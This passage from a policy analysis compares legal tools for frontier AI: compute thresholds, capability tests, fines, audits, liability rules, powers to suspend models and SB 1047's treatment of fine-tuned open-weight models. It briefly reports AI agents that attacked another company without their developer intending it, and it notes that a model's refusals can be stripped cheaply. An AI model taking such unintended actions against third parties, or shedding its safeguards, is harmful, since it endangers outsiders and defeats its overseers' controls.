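| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
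| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

If training efficiency tripled each year, in two years a developer could match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today with about a ninth of the compute. That training run would be far below California's threshold and just above the EU's. If efficiency rose sixfold each year, the run would be well below both. Even if processors still cost $2 an hour, the cost of the run would fall from $139 million to about $15 million in the slower case and $4 million in the faster one.

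Comparing the two open-weight models gives a rough check. GLM-5 came out about 19 months after Llama 3.1 405B and used less than a fifth of the compute. That would be an efficiency gain of about threefold a year even if the two were equally good, and GLM-5 is clearly better. Some of the improvement may come from training on other models' output, but that makes no difference under a law that sets its threshold in operations.

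*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that many past gains depended on scale, so small models had improved much more slowly than the usual estimates suggest. If that continues, a dangerous capability may take longer to reach a university or a small company than the table implies. The estimates also measure general performance at predicting text, and the compute needed for a model to acquire knowledge of pathogens might fall faster or slower than they suggest.

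A threshold near the frontier can still give governments time to prepare. If the largest developers reach a dangerous capability first, their tests can reveal it before others can afford to train a model that has it. If training efficiency triples each year, the compute needed falls tenfold in about 25 months. If it grows sixfold each year, the same drop takes about 15 months. Governments could use that time to improve defenses such as the screening of DNA orders. This only helps if the first developers to reach the capability are covered, test for it and report it.

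### Keeping the figure current

California's Department of Technology must deliver its first yearly review of SB 53's scope test by 1 January 2027. Under the factors it must consider, as listed in AGORA's copy of the law, the department should prefer simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. It should also follow a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes. These criteria favor compute thresholds over capability tests, which are hard to apply early and complicated to verify.

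The department can only recommend changes to the definitions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, earlier drafts of SB 53 let the attorney general change them directly, but the final version leaves that to the Legislature. An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 takes effect in January 2028, more than two years after Newsom signed SB 53. If training efficiency triples each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train at the signing would take about 8.5 × 10^24 by then.

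Other drafters have chosen faster procedures. The European Commission can amend the 10^25 figure on its own unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary of Homeland Security update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and annually after that, considering the burden on small businesses and the capabilities of the technology. Anthropic proposes a yearly review by a federal agency, with safeguards against excessive discretion.

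Updating a compute threshold quickly won't help if the reviewer doesn't know whether to raise or lower it. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train the largest models grows by a factor of four to five each year. At fourfold growth, a threshold meant to stay at the frontier would have to rise from 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^27 operations in two years. If efficiency tripled each year, a threshold meant to keep covering models with the same dangerous capability would instead have to fall to 1.1 × 10^25. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of about 144.

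SB 53 points toward the higher number. It directs the department to keep the definition on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and the law's findings mention sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. But a pathogen is just as deadly after better models appear, and the law's figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries doesn't change. A department that followed its instructions could raise the threshold so far that it excludes models that can contribute to the harm the law describes. The Legislature seems to have expected something like this, since it acknowledged in the findings that it might later need to pass another law.

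### Testing models instead

A legislature could define covered models by what they can do instead of using a proxy. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, introduced in July 2026, takes this approach. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) reports that it would cover any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks to national security, economic security, or public health or safety. A board based at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would design the tests and reassess them periodically.

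Such a test could cover Evo 2's successors, distilled models and other cheap but dangerous models, and efficiency gains would not weaken it. But it brings back the problem of timing. A developer can't run the tests until it has a model, and a model already on sale might become covered if the board later made the tests stricter. The words "could be modified" also mean that the developer would have to guess what a skilled outsider could make of its model with further training. The rule would burden the people compute thresholds are meant to spare if a single university team had to commission biosecurity tests just to show that its model was harmless.

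Weak testing can also make a dangerous model look safe. A developer that used simple prompts and gave the model no tools might record a low score, even if a determined user could get the model to do much more. The board would have to specify how hard testers must try to draw out a model's capabilities.

Using both methods would reduce most of these problems. The law could require developers above a fairly low compute or spending threshold to run the tests, then use the results to determine which models get the heavier duties. Heim and Koessler recommend a similar approach.

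### Covering companies instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed instead to regulate the largest developers as companies, chosen by something like annual spending on AI research and development, with $1 billion as a possible threshold. They argued that training compute was becoming a worse guide as developers relied more on reasoning done when a model is used, and that some risks don't come from any single released model. For example, a company can be careless with an unreleased system or let someone steal its research.

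Supporters of company-based rules can point to the 2026 Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased model. A company-based rule would have covered OpenAI regardless of how much compute that model used. Distillation and efficiency gains also matter less under such a rule, because a company spending $1 billion a year stays covered when it switches to smaller models.

Newsom's working group was more skeptical of company-based thresholds that same month. It considered training compute the most attractive of the measures based on cost, though best combined with other measures. One reason for caution about spending thresholds is that spending is hard to define. A threshold could cover a carmaker that spends $1 billion a year on self-driving software and poses no risk of a biological attack, and a cloud company could dispute how many of its data centers count as research. Anthropic's framework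 excludes the carmaker by requiring large models as well as large spending, but this reintroduces a compute threshold, which drifts over time.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal also does not cover a small company with a dangerous model, because it is designed to apply to perhaps a dozen firms. That limit is defensible while those firms are the first to reach each new capability, but less so as the capability becomes cheaper to develop.

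### Compute and harm compared

| | Training compute | Harm definition |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | A developer can usually calculate it before training | Depends on tests of the finished model and guesses about attackers |
| Accuracy | Misses small dangerous models and includes large harmless ones | Describes the danger itself, but testers measure it poorly |
| Evasion | Train just below the line, or distill | Avoid testing, or test weakly |
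| Cost of applying it | Very low | High, especially for biology |

Measuring what a model adds to a person's abilities is far harder than measuring compute, which developers already track because they pay for it. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks and still left the size of the effect uncertain.

A developer can easily evade a compute threshold if its planned compute is close to the line. If it stopped at 9.5 × 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, it would give up 5% of its planned compute and would hardly notice the difference in the model. Staying far below the line would make the model significantly less capable unless the developer used distillation or a better method, which is why Heim and Koessler think compute thresholds are hard to evade. A definition based on harm risks rewarding ignorance, because a developer can avoid finding out how much its model would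 help a poisoner more easily than it can avoid knowing how much compute it used.

A scope test must be more accurate when the law imposes heavier restrictions on the developers it covers. If they only have to run tests and publish a summary, including a few harmless models is a small burden, so a legislature can set the compute threshold low. But a ban on releasing models trained with more than 10^25 operations would have blocked Llama 3.1 405B, which has been freely available since 2024 without any known catastrophe.

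## Choosing the legal consequence

### Disclosure and fines

California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million each time it fails to publish a document required by SB 53, fails to report an incident as the law requires, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that trained a frontier model and published nothing would break the law without risking this fine.

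Victims can't sue under SB 53, but they can still bring an ordinary negligence claim, and a breach of the statute might help them. Under California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if the defendant broke a law meant to prevent the kind of injury that followed. But the breach must have caused the injury, and it would be hard to prove that an attack happened because a company published its framework late. A victim would have a stronger case if the company had promised in its framework to block requests for help with pathogens and then failed to block them.

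New York's attorney general enforces the RAISE Act, which gives victims no right to sue. The first version set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. The amendment cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million. The Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

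A $1 million fine is too small to influence a large company's decisions. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in under an hour. If finishing a safety assessment would delay a profitable release by a week, paying the fine would be far cheaper than waiting. The law relies more on publicity, since customers, investors and insurers can read a company's commitments and may react if it breaks them.

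Other drafters have chosen much larger fines. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft, would have allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would allow fines of $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, as Broadband Breakfast reported in November. In the EU, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

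The table shows the largest fine for a developer that has $10 billion in annual revenue, breaks a rule for the first time and takes 90 days to fix it. The amounts are based on a court treating the 90 days as one violation.

| Instrument | Largest fine |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, first version | $10 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | $90 million |
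| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | $180 million |
| EU AI Act | $300 million |

Daily fines, which RAISE Act 2.0 would also bring to New York, give a company a strong reason to fix a continuing failure quickly. They do little to deter a breach that is over in a day, such as a false statement that helps a company launch a model. A fine based on turnover works better for such breaches because it doesn't depend on how long they last.

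### Audits

SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework, so the safest way to avoid even a large fine for breaking it is to promise little. Illinois adds yearly outside audits, which begin in 2028. Tam, in *United States*, calls them compliance audits, which test whether a company did what it was supposed to do. Such an audit can catch a developer that skipped a test it had promised, but not one that never promised the test.

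The original *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would deal with this through two kinds of review. Every large frontier developer would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether it follows its framework. The very largest companies would also need an assessment of whether the framework itself is adequate, which only an independent verification organization with a federal license could carry out.

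The license is meant to stop auditors from competing to be lenient. Anthropic's draft bill lets evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) makes the same criticism. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would lose its license if the models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems, but they might also list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make their reports much less useful.

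Federal policy already includes voluntary auditing. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

### A duty of care

A duty of care requires a developer to act safely as well as publish its plans. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling such harm.

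SB 1047 used the $500 million damage figure to help define critical harm, the kind of disaster that a developer had to guard against. The duties began before training, and a developer could break them without anyone getting hurt. News coverage often misread the figure as the amount of damage a model had to cause before its developer became liable.

The penalty clause didn't contain the figure. The attorney general could have sought a fine if a violation caused a death, an injury, damage to property or a theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped its tests could therefore have faced a fine if that led to a single death. But a developer that had met all its duties would have owed nothing under the bill, even if an attacker had used its model to do $600 million in damage. If a developer skipped its tests and endangered nobody, the attorney general could have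 asked a court to order compliance but could not have collected this fine.

The misreading probably comes partly from the bill's history. Earlier versions let the attorney general seek penalties for unsafe practices before any harm occurred, and the legislature narrowed this power in August 2024. Reports that the state could now sue only after a catastrophe left out the smaller harms and imminent threats that also allowed it to sue. The bill gave victims no new right to sue.

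The fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. For the $139 million training run in the previous section, that is $13.9 million for a first violation and $41.7 million for a later one. These amounts are large enough to matter, but the cap would be the same whether the violation killed one person or a thousand. If a better method halved the cost of training an equally dangerous model, the cap would halve too. The attorney general could, however, also have sought damages.

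A duty of care leaves open how much care is enough. American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A defendant is careless if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

cost of the precaution < reduction in probability × size of the harm

If a $5 million filter would cut the chance of a $1 billion attack by one percentage point, it would prevent $10 million in expected harm, and a careful developer would install it. But nobody knows the probabilities, and after an attack, a jury may think the danger was more obvious than it was.

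SB 1047 would have let courts compare a developer's safety protocol with those of its competitors. This comparison makes the duty more predictable, but if every company is careless, it makes each of them look reasonable. The bill avoided this problem by making the comparison relevant but not conclusive. A federal appeals court had taken the same view in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), when it held tugboat owners liable for not equipping their tugs with working radios, even though few of their competitors did.

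Members of Congress have revived the idea. Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were considering a duty for AI developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would go further, imposing a duty to identify and prevent systemic risks and public harm. Executives would have to certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The risk of personal prosecution may change executives' behavior more than a fine on the company, but it could also make them reluctant to put doubts in writing.

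The original FRONTIER Act has its own standard, which verifiers would apply to the largest developers. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This standard can allow a good deal of danger. At the Department of Transportation's value of $13.7 million per life, a 1% chance of an attack that kills 60 people is an expected loss of about $8 million. A model with $20 billion in expected benefits would easily pass. With a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills a million people, the expected loss would be $137 billion, and the same model would fail.

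Under this standard, the 50-person figure determines which risks go into the calculation, but a risk that meets it doesn't by itself make a model unacceptable. A familiar problem with the calculation is that the developer and its customers receive most of the measurable benefits, while other people bear much of the risk. A verifier also has to rely on the developer for much of the evidence about both.

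### The Illinois liability shield

Illinois's SB 3444 would shield a developer from lawsuits over a critical harm unless the developer had acted intentionally or recklessly. To meet the bill's publication conditions, the developer could publish its own safety protocol and transparency report, agree to follow the EU's safety requirements, or make a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The act would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

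The table shows what a careless developer would owe if a jury awarded $10 million for each death and there was little property damage. It assumes that the developer meets the bill's conditions and that the victims can prove negligence.

| Deaths | Owed under ordinary negligence law | Owed under SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | $400 million | $400 million |
| 99 | $990 million | $990 million |
| 150 | $1.5 billion | Nothing |
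| 1,000 | $10 billion | Nothing |

The bill can even penalize a partial precaution. Suppose a better monitoring system would let the developer interrupt an attack so that 80 people die instead of 150. Using that system would raise the developer's liability from nothing to $800 million. The lawsuit risk would therefore discourage the developer from spending money on such precautions, although no company is likely to want more deaths for this reason, and it would have plenty of other reasons to stop an attack.

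One reasonable argument for limiting liability above some level is that if a disaster would bankrupt the developer anyway, a larger judgment adds nothing to its incentive to be careful. SB 3444 sets the level far too low for this argument. A hundred deaths at $10 million each come to $1 billion, which the leading developers could pay.

The recklessness exception is also a problem because recklessness depends on what the developer knew. A company that releases a model after finding in tests that it can guide a poisoner has probably been reckless, while one that barely tests may only have been negligent, in which case it would keep the shield. The bill requires a safety protocol, but unless the protocol has to include demanding tests, a developer could be safer in court if it knew less about what its model can do.

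OpenAI supported the bill as a way to reduce serious harm while keeping AI available to people and businesses, and argued against a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic opposed it because it would protect companies from accountability. *Wired* reported in April 2026 that Governor Pritzker's office also objected to giving large technology companies a full shield. The bill is still in committee and will lapse when the current General Assembly's term ends in January 2027, unless it passes first.

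A liability shield can depend on who uses the product rather than on how many people die. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a federal bill of 2025, would protect developers when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their product, provided the developers publish details of how the model works and where it fails. The professional would remain liable to clients for carelessness. A person poisoned by a stranger has no such professional to sue, and under SB 3444 would usually be left with only a claim against the attacker.

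### Liability to victims

Unless the law shields a developer from liability, victims can sue it for negligence, however many people were hurt. They may also be able to use product liability, which makes a manufacturer responsible for a defective product. This has the advantage of letting victims focus on what was wrong with the product. But American courts often decide whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against its usefulness, which is close to asking whether the company was careful.

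The law is unsettled on whether a chatbot is a product. In the *Garcia* case, the Florida judge allowed product claims about defects in the design of the Character.AI app rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the question by treating AI systems as products under federal law. It would let victims sue without a threshold of 50 people harmed or $1 billion in damage.

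The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would create a different claim. Hashim and colleagues report that it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This fits the Hugging Face breach well, since OpenAI had not meant its agents to attack another company. The victim would not have to show that $1 billion of damage was expected. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the draft's text on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service.

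The SAFE approach fits deliberate misuse less well. When a poisoner gets help from a chatbot, a person carries out the attack. The developer may not have intended the chatbot's answer, but it is harder to call that answer an action by the model against the victim. If courts read the wording narrowly, developers would have a strong incentive to keep their agents under control but a weaker one to stop their chatbots from advising murderers.

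State officials can also act under existing law. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attacks.

#### The European rules from 9 December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes furthest in giving victims a claim. It applies to products that companies put on the EU market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable if its product was defective and the defect caused harm, however careful the manufacturer was. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires.

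The directive has no catastrophe threshold, so a bereaved family has the same kind of claim however many people died. It also removes the old rules' €500 minimum for property damage and the option for countries to cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items.

Several of its rules deal with the problems of proof that victims of misuse face in the United States. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include an attacker's conversations with a model, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. If a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the harm, that doesn't reduce what the company owes the victim.

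Victims must still explain why the model was defective. A developer could argue that the public can't expect a general-purpose chatbot to recognize every disguised request from a poisoner. That argument would be much weaker if the chatbot had answered a plain request that its competitors refused. The developer also has a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may limit it.

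The directive covers fewer types of damage than American law. Only people, not companies, can claim, and they can do so for death, injury, damaged private property and lost private data. If a model helped to disable a hospital network, the families of patients who died could sue, but the hospital couldn't recover the cost of its computers. A cyberattack like NotPetya, which caused $10 billion of damage, mostly to businesses, would lead to few claims. The affected companies would have to rely on contracts or national negligence law.

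The directive also takes effect through national laws, which every member state had to adopt by the same date. If a country is late, victims there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. In 2025, the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove.

Liability to victims gives developers a reason to prevent small harms as well as large ones, and the amount they owe rises with the damage. Liability fails when the developer can't pay, when nobody learns that a model was involved, or when the harm is too large for money to repair.

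### Power to stop a model

A government that can stop a model doesn't have to wait for a lawsuit. But a mistake in the details of the law can leave a dangerous model in use or take a harmless one away from millions of people.

The original FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk uses SB 53's figures and single-incident rule but changes the test for help with weapons. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires the model's assistance to be "not publicly available" rather than expert-level, and its listed weapons include a "cyber weapon".

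That addition would close much of the gap in SB 53 for hackers who use a model to write malware and then launch the attack themselves. If a model had helped write NotPetya, its help with a cyber weapon could have counted even though people released the malware. The bill doesn't define a cyber weapon, so a court would have to decide whether the term covers ordinary ransomware or only the most destructive programs.

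The words "not publicly available" could also cause trouble. A developer might argue that help from its model is publicly available because anyone can open an account, or because a rival's chatbot gives the same help. The bill's separate exclusion for public information does not count other foundation models as public sources, which suggests that Congress would not want this argument to succeed. Using the same language in both places would be simpler.

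The bill may also let the Secretary act on an "imminent" risk well before an attack is likely. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. A model that has just acquired the ability to guide a bioterrorist could therefore meet the definition even if no attack is likely for years. A court might instead require an impending attack, since otherwise the word "imminent" would add almost nothing.

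Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supported the bill but wanted the government to have more tools to make companies fix gaps before a catastrophe was imminent. This criticism is fair, because if suspension is the only serious remedy, officials may hesitate to use it until the evidence is overwhelming, which may be too late to prevent the catastrophe.

#### Anthropic's draft and its critics

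Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to suspend a model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* that the draft would bar any other federal agency or official from suspending a model. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department.

The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the independent evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm an order would cause the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm to the public from leaving the model in use. A judge would presumably consider that harm when deciding whether the risk was serious enough. But the draft lists only the harm from an order,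 and a developer's lawyers would certainly point this out.

One reason to involve a court is that an administration could use a suspension power to punish a company it disliked. Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's experience of being targeted by the executive branch. Courts can act within hours in an emergency, but a detailed case about a model's biological capabilities would take much longer to prepare, and the model would stay in use in the meantime.

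The Senate negotiators' plan reverses the order. The government would block a release first, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. This makes a wrongful suspension more likely, but delay would harm the developer instead of the public. That seems the better choice for a model that might help start a pandemic, provided the court can hear the challenge quickly.

Hashim does consider Anthropic's draft better than the original FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft's language on state law was "not precise enough" and would be revised. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a broader outline. It includes independent testing with government authority to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days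 before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

#### Licensing and federal standards

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026 according to Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would test the models. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current practice.

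Licensing changes what happens when the evidence is unclear. The MONITOR Act keeps a model off the market until the developer gets approval, whereas Anthropic's draft lets it stay on the market unless the government can prove the danger. Licensing gives developers a strong incentive to produce good evidence of safety, because they earn nothing from a model while they wait. But an overworked agency may delay useful models, or large companies may become good at getting approvals while smaller ones can't afford the process.

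The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In November, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also promised civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

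The draft SAFE bill would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Regulators could use this power to slow a company down before anyone had shown that a particular model could kill 50 people. The emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, which means September 2028 if Congress passed the bill in March 2027.

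Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also covers risks beyond particular attacks. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, her November outline added recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more powerful successors, as a category of catastrophic risk. The revised bill would let the government block dangerous models but set no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who led the original bill with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised one.

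The AI Kill Switch Act depends more on incidents that have already happened. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would have 15 days to report a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Waiting for an incident makes the government less likely to stop a harmless model over a speculative risk, but the first serious incident may occur before it can act.

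| Proposal | Who can stop a model | What must be shown | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides state rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | The federal government | A dangerous model, with a new risk category for self-improvement | Keeps stronger state laws |
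| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | A foreseeable and imminent risk to more than 50 people or of over $1 billion in damage | Overrides state frontier AI laws |
| SAFE AI Act | The Secretary of Commerce | An unacceptable danger | Keeps stronger state laws |
| MONITOR Act | The federal government, by refusing approval | Nothing; the developer needs approval first | Keeps stronger state laws |

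Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders propose the heaviest consequence in any of these bills, a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Developers could not avoid the ban by showing that their safeguards were good.

### Federal limits on state law

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. A federal law can act as a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more, or as a floor, which sets a minimum and lets them go further.

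The original FRONTIER Act would mostly set a ceiling on state regulation. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but would leave in place state rules that protect minors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Trahan's office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Developers would then deal with one set of rules and one regulator, but New York would lose its 72-hour deadline unless the federal rules included something similar.

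Preemption is more harmful when the federal law is hard to update. Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so with state laws preempted, only Congress could strengthen the rules. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thinks it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. He seems right if state courts have that power today, but nobody has really tested whether they do.

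The new federal bills have largely dropped limits on how strict state laws can be. The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would all leave stronger state laws in place. In June, 203 state lawmakers had signed a letter against the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act, warning that technology companies would use it to get other state measures struck down in court.

The federal government can discourage state laws without preempting them. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws it considered onerous. In February 2026, the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a frontier AI bill with much the same scope as SB 53. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but later died in the Senate.

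The case for a single national rule is weakest for disclosure, because a developer can send nearly the same safety report to three states, particularly since New York copied most of its law's wording from California's. The case is stronger for a power to shut models down. In November 2026, Governor Newsom's administration proposed letting California order a model shut down in an emergency, and the state legislature will consider this after it returns on 7 December. A developer might be able to shut down a model for Californians alone, but that would do little about an attacker in Nevada. Shutting it down everywhere would let one state decide for the whole country. If Congress wants to prevent that, it will need to create a federal shutdown power that California trusts to work.

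## Assigning responsibility for open-weight models

A shutdown order works only if somebody can still switch the model off. A developer that has published the weights can't shut down, monitor or repair the copies other people hold. It can post a corrected version, but an attacker has no reason to download it.

Many legal duties are written for hosted models, which run on the developer's own servers. A developer can't report an attack within 72 hours if it never learns that the attacker used its model, and it can't keep its safeguards in place on someone else's computer. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that removing the safeguards from a leading open model takes under $2.50 and 45 minutes of work. The platform Hugging Face hosts many models whose refusals have already been removed, which users call "abliterated" models, according to Tom's Hardware's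 *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

A legislature therefore has to decide whether the original developer is responsible for what others do with its model, and how much others must change the model before responsibility passes to them. SB 1047 contained the most detailed American answer so far.

### Derivative models in SB 1047

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have given the original developer duties over both its model and "covered model derivatives." These included exact copies, copies combined with other software, copies modified without fine-tuning (by connecting them to new tools, for example), and some fine-tuned copies.

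Before release, the developer had to test whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and explain how the tests accounted for later modifications. It could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. A developer that expected other people to remove the model's refusals would have had to judge how dangerous the model would be without them.

Responsibility moved to the modifier if its fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The modifier became the developer of a new covered model, with its own duties. Both conditions had to hold, although people usually called this the $10 million line. At $2 per processor-hour and the processor speed assumed earlier for training runs, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, so a company that spent $20 million on fine-tuning would have left responsibility with the original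 developer.

A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this odd wording made a copy fine-tuned for $200 neither a derivative nor a new covered model.

| Cost of fine-tuning | Operations at $2 an hour | Responsible under the apparent intention | Responsible under the literal text |
|---|---|---|---|
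| $200 | 1.4 × 10^20 | Original developer | Unclear |
| $20 million | 1.4 × 10^25 | Original developer | Original developer |
| $50 million | 3.6 × 10^25 | Modifier | Modifier |

This looks like a drafting slip. The June version had no cost condition, and the final version uses the same $10 million phrase in both definitions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a strong supporter of the bill, assumed in *Guide to SB 1047* that the original developer stayed responsible for every fine-tune below $10 million. A court could probably have reached much the same result, because the testing duty covered all "post-training modifications", a term that included removing safeguards. But a developer's lawyer would have argued for the literal reading.

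The bill voided any contract term, including one in a license, that made people take on a developer's liability for a violation in exchange for using its products.

### How the amendments changed the bill

Some of the bill's public critics and defenders were arguing about different versions of it. The bill as introduced placed its main duties on the developer of a "nonderivative" model, according to the California Legislature's digest. Under the version of 16 May 2024, as Brookings noted, someone could alter another developer's model indefinitely without taking on any liability. By 5 June, the bill limited such changes to 25% of the original training compute.

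The June text also had a loophole. It counted exact copies as derivatives and exempted derivatives from most of the duties, so a developer could have copied its own model to another machine and claimed the exemption. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection closed the loophole by making developers responsible for both models and derivatives.

| Version | Fine-tuning that created a separate model | What the developer had to be able to shut down | Standard of safety |
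|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2024 | More than 25% of the original compute | The model, its copies and its derivatives on computers held by the developer or a cluster operator | Reasonable assurance |
| Committee's version, June 2024 | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | "A covered model", plus derivatives the developer controlled | Reasonable assurance |
| Final version, August 2024 | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing over $10 million | Only models and derivatives the developer controlled | Reasonable care |

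The committee doubted that its new compute threshold would work. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. Yet OpenAI said its models' behavior began to change after fine-tuning on as few as 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at about 200,000 tokens, or one for every 65 million training tokens. The threshold would have made a developer responsible for modifications far larger than the smallest one that could change its model's behavior.

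The committee's remedy was to let a state agency revise the threshold from 2027, but no threshold really solves this problem. One low enough to cover the removal of safeguards would turn hobbyists into regulated developers. It would also let a careless developer escape responsibility as soon as someone else spent a few dollars modifying its model.

### The shutdown dispute

Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made the best-known criticism of the shutdown duty in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (2024). She wrote that the bill required a "kill switch" in every model above the threshold, and that programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone might delete.

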